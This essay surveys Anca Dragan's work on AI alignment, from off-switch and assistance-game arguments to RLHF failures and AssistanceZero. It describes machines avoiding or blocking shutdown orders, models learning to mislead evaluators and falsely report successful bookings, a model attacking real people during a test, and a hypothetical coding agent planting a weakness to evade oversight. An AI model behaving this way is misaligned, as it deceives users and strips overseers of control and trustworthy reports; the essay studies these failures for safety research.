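Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives examples in which a machine is uncertain about its objective and still ignores an order to shut down. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the simplest form of assistance game. In the basic example, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a one-in-ten chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, in which case the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

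The faulty machine doesn't know θ, but this doesn't affect its choice, because it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1. It takes the risky action whatever the person orders, and continues even if told to shut down partway through. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and in those cases it lowers the result by 50. This reduces the average result by 2.5, which is more than the person can hope to gain in the remaining cases.

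One repair is a written rule that the machine must shut down when told to. In Carey's example, this works as long as the machine can't avoid receiving the order. The person orders the safe action, shuts the machine down if it does something else, and gains 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine has a way to avoid receiving the order, it takes it.

Dragan had raised this possibility in her January 2017 interview with Conn. She said people might write a rule that a robot must always obey an order to turn off, but a clever enough robot could stop them from ever giving the order. The rule covers what the robot does after the order, but the people who wrote it meant something more general. She said researchers already sometimes ran into this problem when they wrote constraints.

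Carey also tried rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a machine with no fault seeks shutdown and does nothing useful. If the reward equals what the machine would expect to get by continuing, its choice depends on whether avoiding the switch would slightly lower or slightly raise its total reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets the same two requirements for a solution, that the machine should neither block its shutdown nor force it.

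The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs about U are sound, so Carey's examples don't contradict it, but they do show how much it depends on that assumption. People want an off switch mainly for cases in which something else has gone wrong, and a mistaken reward function or prior is one of the more likely faults. Carey concluded that the switch should depend on a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the machine is faulty and that the machine has no incentive to remove.

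### When nothing is left to learn

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, objects that a machine will defer to people only as long as it has something to learn from them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates this with a machine that considers three possible objectives. While pursuing the first, it sees its programmers moving toward the off switch. It takes this as evidence that the first objective is wrong, which leaves even odds on the other two.

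Suppose a machine considers two objectives equally likely to be the true one. Fully achieving the true objective is worth 10, and achieving the other is worth nothing. If the machine picks one and pursues it, the expected value is 5. If it shuts down, people will pursue the true objective themselves, less skillfully, and achieve 7, so shutting down is better than guessing. But the machine could do better still by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which objective is right, and then pursuing that one for close to 10.

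The argument for deference relies on people's behavior reflecting the true objective, which also lets the machine learn the objective by watching them. A designer can't avoid this by making human behavior uninformative, because the machine would then have no reason to defer to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a version of the problem at the end of *The Off-Switch Game*. They wrote that if the machine has other sources of information, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists this among the conditions on which deference depends.

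Hadfield-Menell answered the objection in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. He said that a machine that has set up its inference correctly and resolved its uncertainty doesn't need an off switch, but that if people's preferences drift, the machine may never run out of things to learn. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), he had pointed out that the assistance game assumes fixed preferences, while real people may discover theirs only through experience, so a machine can't finish learning them before they do. This makes deference last longer, but the machine still has a reason to keep itself running while it learns.

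Learning can also stall before the machine is certain of the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyzes a person whose action is the best one under two different goals. If the machine assumes the person acted without taking it into account, it can't become certain of the goal from that action, however rational the person is. But uncertainty that no observation can reduce doesn't produce deference either. Arbital argues that the machine will average over whatever it can't resolve and act on the average, as the robot that drove into the lava did.

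MIRI mainly worries that a machine will finish learning and still be wrong. If its prior or its rule for interpreting people is faulty, more evidence can lead it confidently to a bad objective, and it will then resist correction as a machine with a fixed objective would. Stuart Russell, Dragan's co-author and the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, debated this with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that finding a rule for learning human values is progress, much as writing an algorithm for square roots is easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule is probably far simpler than the values themselves, but replied that a slightly wrong rule still produces a machine that won't let anyone shut it down. Russell also maintained that the machine would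 allow shutdown in the end, for the reasons given in the original paper.

The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. A machine with the right learning rule eventually does what people want, which makes the switch unnecessary, but if the rule is wrong, uncertainty protects people only while the machine remains unsure. MIRI expects the first rule anyone builds to be wrong. The off-switch game does not address this problem, because its theorem assumes the machine's belief is already sound.

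### Deferring, obeying and asking

Until a person says no, a system that defers because it is uncertain about the objective can look the same as one that obeys a fixed rule or one that picked up a habit of asking permission in training.

Suppose the machine is 95% sure its action is good and the human errs 10% of the time. If the machine asks and the human refuses, its confidence falls to 68% by Bayes' rule. The action still has an expected value of about 3.6, so the machine goes ahead. If the machine had started at 60% confidence, the same refusal would have lowered its confidence to 14%, and it would have stopped.

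According to Neth, handing over the decision can make the machine worse off on average, but hearing an answer and then choosing freely can't, as long as getting the answer has no downside in itself. The claim about hearing an answer holds only for a machine that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, like the cautious robot in Lavaland, may prefer not to hear an answer that could mislead it.

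A machine with a fixed rule to obey would stop after either refusal. It needs no model of the person and no uncertainty, so errors in those can't make it override an order it has received. But it gives up the gains that Milli and colleagues found, and as Carey's detour shows, it may still have a reason to keep the order from arriving. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, said that deference based on calculation made him nervous because the calculation might be wrong in ways nobody could undo. Hadfield-Menell replied that the choice depends on how well designers have identified the features that matter. He thought that approach roughly suits a self-driving car, where a passenger who suddenly takes over may drive worse than the car. Where designers are less sure of the features, he favored general obedience for a long initial period.

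A system can also learn to ask permission through training. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to reward deference and penalize avoiding shutdown during training, which may make a system's willingness to accept correction stable. A system trained that way might ask permission without representing any uncertainty about its objective. The off-switch theorem would then give no assurance about what the system will do after a refusal, and engineers would have to test it to find out. Hadfield-Menell said in 2021 that simply designing current systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the available methods couldn't adequately track uncertainty about objectives in systems powerful enough to be a threat.

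## How the view changed with large language models

Large language models changed which part of the alignment problem Dragan considers hard. She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a house of cards because it couldn't tell that anyone cared about it. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, points out that Gemini, given a description of that room, can tell that the person probably wants to keep the cards. Her newer worry is that a model can know what people would object to while its training rewards something else. (The transcript carries the title of her 2023 talk. The program of the *Bay Area Alignment Workshop* (2024), where she spoke that October, calls this one "Optimised Misalignment".)

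Dragan's attention had also moved to more general systems. In an undated profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, which lists only her Berkeley post, she says she is "highly skeptical" that current progress will lead to general AI anytime soon. She adds that even narrow tools could have catastrophic side effects for society. When she announced her move to Google DeepMind in December 2023, she gave "capability increases" as her reason. Her job there covers both current systems and future general ones.

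### What the model knows and what training rewards

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The standard version assumes that the people comparing answers are noisily rational, and developers choose the reward model that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. The language model may have learned a lot about human values from its training text, but developers fit the reward model only to predict the comparisons.

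An alternative is to ask the model what people want and train on its answer. Dragan finds this promising but says the answers are still too unstable. In her example, making people's lives better is very costly, and the model is asked whether it would make them merely think they were happy. Asked for a yes or no with an explanation, the model answered no, because the happiness would be fake. Asked for only a yes or no, it answered yes. One question put to a 2024 model doesn't show how common such reversals are, but an objective taken from these answers would depend on how the question was worded.

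There is newer evidence that a model can give the right answer and still act against it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. They found that the model often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. However, it also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

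### Why knowledge can make things worse

Dragan often hears the objection that a model clever enough to cause a disaster would surely understand that nobody wanted one. She agrees that it probably would, but thinks this makes the problem worse. If a model pursues a goal that people don't want, and can predict that they would stop it if they noticed, it will achieve more by hiding what it does. A model that wrongly believes people share its goal doesn't have this reason to hide, so people get many chances to correct it. She assumes here that developers have already taught the model to ask for oversight of consequential decisions.

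Her example, taken from her colleague Rohin Shah, is a coding agent that developers reward when its code is deployed. Reviewers miss subtle faults, so the reward model learns to reward getting code deployed, whether or not the code does what people want. The developers come to trust the agent and temporarily let it run experiments without a person checking every change. The agent can then best achieve its goal by planting a weakness that will let it deploy code later without oversight. Nothing in training would have revealed this, because planting the weakness only helps the agent once the checking stops.

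For this to happen, the agent has to pursue its goal coherently in a situation unlike its training. Dragan calls this ability a big crux, and says that without it "we're okay". She used to think reinforcement learning was too weak to produce it. She now thinks a model might acquire most of it earlier, while learning to predict text, because one good way to predict what a person will do next is to infer their goal and work out how they would reach it. Later training would then only have to find, by chance, a way to direct this planning ability at a new goal.

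Developers might also build the ability deliberately, by training a model with search on many different goals until it can plan for a new goal without searching. Dragan doesn't claim that either has happened, but she says it would be very hard to prove that none of the possible routes will produce the ability. She is less worried when a model plans in written reasoning, because people can monitor it.

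### How a reward model goes wrong

Human feedback can be wrong about what people want. In Dragan's example, a user asks a model to book a table at a restaurant that has none left. The model hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs-up, but would not have if they had known how the model got it. The model could also get a thumbs-up by talking the user into wanting to eat somewhere else, without admitting that the restaurant is full.

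In another of her examples, a person trying to give up an addiction prefers, in the moment, the answer that feeds it. Showing people more of what the model did would help in the reservation case but not in this one, because the person can see the whole answer and still rewards the wrong one.

A reward model also can't learn about harms that never come up in training, as with the lava in Dragan's earlier work. Her example for language models, which she admits sounds like science fiction, is a reward model that learns to value people's experience of happiness. Years later, new science makes it possible to build glasses that make the world look wonderful. The reward model gives handing them out a very high score, because no rater ever had a reason to mark down this kind of fake happiness.

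Other features are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. A little persuasion may help a student learn, and an agent may need a little power to finish a task. If raters see only small amounts, the reward model may learn that more is always better.

### What a point estimate loses

Asked how to fix this last problem, Dragan said that a key lesson from her years at Berkeley was to keep models uncertain about the reward function. RLHF instead goes straight to a point estimate.

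Suppose raters have seen tutoring answers with no persuasion (x = 0) and with a little (x = 1), and they value the second at 1 and the first at 0. Two reward functions fit equally well:

more is always better: r(x) = x

good only in moderation: r(x) = 2x − x²

At x = 5, the first function gives 5 and the second gives −15. A developer who keeps only the first will train a model to be as persuasive as possible. A system that treats the two functions as equally likely and maximizes their average stops at x = 1.5. A system that plans for the worst case stops at x = 1, the most persuasion anyone has approved.

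The benefit depends on how much probability the system gives to the possibility that more isn't always better. If it starts with a 95% probability that more is always better, the weighted average of the two functions is highest at x = 10.5, where the other function gives about −89. More ratings at 0 and 1 wouldn't help, because both functions predict them equally well.

Dragan says that keeping a full distribution helps with spurious correlations, such as a reward model that scores emojis highly because good answers happened to contain them, but not with systematically biased feedback. Suppose a system wrongly assumes that users can tell a faked booking from a real one. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to a thumbs-up for a fake from users who don't mind fakes, and 0.1 from users who do. If users do mind but are fooled into giving three thumbs-ups, the system goes from even odds to a 99.9%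 probability that they don't mind, even though it has kept a full distribution throughout.

A system that modeled what users can see would predict a thumbs-up from both kinds of user, so it would learn nothing from getting one. A better model of the human, which Dragan had called for in her 2023 talk, would therefore correct this error. In an undated abstract for *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, Dragan also attributes the shortcomings of large pretrained models' reward models to confounding variables that are easier to learn and to misinterpreted human feedback.

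### Experiments on approval

In 2024 two research groups measured what happens when training rewards approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known right answers. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Both were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

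| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgments in error, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

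Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Dragan seems to have had this study in mind when she told her audience that performance under RLHF gets worse while human evaluators think it is improving, but in the study mainly the evaluators' judgment got worse.

Each question had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than flipping a coin. Here, training itself made people's decisions worse. This matters for the off-switch argument, in which a machine has reason to defer to people only if their decisions are good enough.

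When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the original reward had caused the problem. The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers designed the programming reward to imitate evaluators who mostly wrote a few simple tests. The run with general chatbot preferences is better evidence about ordinary RLHF.

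Dragan co-wrote the other study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). It looked at training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost a company much less than paid raters. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, over repeated rounds, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

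Williams and colleagues simulated therapy-like conversations in which only some users were gullible and inclined to reward the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who checked the model's average behavior would have seen almost nothing wrong.

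The researchers then tried to prevent the harm. They mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, which improved scores on safety benchmarks but didn't reduce the harm much. They also had another language model remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

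All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them reward harm, so the study gives little evidence of how common such users are. It does show that a model can find them when they exist. The same kind of harm appeared with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Later work at Google DeepMind tried to make raters harder to fool. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that raters checking facts did much better when an AI system gave them evidence. When it also gave its reasoning and confidence, raters could trust it too much, and their accuracy fell.

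### An assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Assistance games don't reward an AI for winning approval. Until recently, researchers had solved only games with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, tried a game with many more.

The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person has a blueprint for a house, and the assistant sees what the person does but not the blueprint. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake. The grid has 1,100 positions and ten block types, including air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

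A standard reinforcement learning method did badly. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after several adjustments, it contributed about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant could gain by keeping the person from building.

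Their own method separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network estimates how likely the person is to want each type of block at each position, and also predicts the person's next action. A search then uses these predictions to compare possible moves. The assistant updates its estimates of what the person wants as the person builds. For example, when someone removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

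The method also needs a model of human behavior to train with. The researchers recorded five people building houses and compared several models with the recordings. One that approximated noisy rationality predicted the people's actions very poorly and built much faster than they did. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a combination of imitation and planning, which predicted nearly as well and built at about the same pace as the people.

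With this simulated person, the new assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert cut them only to 241. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human.

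This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. But Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge whether a single step left was better than a step up. And the simulator computed the reward from the blueprint, so the true objective was never in doubt during training.

For chatbots, the researchers propose that one language model play a user with a written task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user, because the judge has the task description. But the assistant might still fool the judge. In the booking experiment, the model that screened the training data missed the subtler manipulation. The researchers also suggest scoring a coding assistant on tests that the user can't see. This depends less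 on anyone's judgment, but only covers goals that can be written as tests.

### What remains at Google DeepMind

In the abstract of her July 2025 keynote, Dragan says that since graduate school she has found what to optimize a deeper and harder question than how to optimize, and that this experience now helps in her work on Gemini. That question has lasted better than the earlier methods for addressing it. Rohin Shah, who led the house-of-cards study at Berkeley, now runs the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. He and Farquhar still recommend the team's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, as the best account of its overall vision. Their July 2026 summary lists neither assistance games nor reward models that keep a distribution.

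In much of its work, the team instead assumes that training may produce the wrong goal. It monitors models' written reasoning and prepares for when that reasoning is no longer readable. It also studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge give better feedback. This addresses Dragan's concern about raters who miss things.

MONA, another of the team's methods, is directly relevant to the coding agent. It rewards each step an agent takes according to whether an overseer expects that step to turn out well, rather than according to its later results. An agent trained this way would gain nothing from planting a weakness to exploit later, unless the overseer approved of it.
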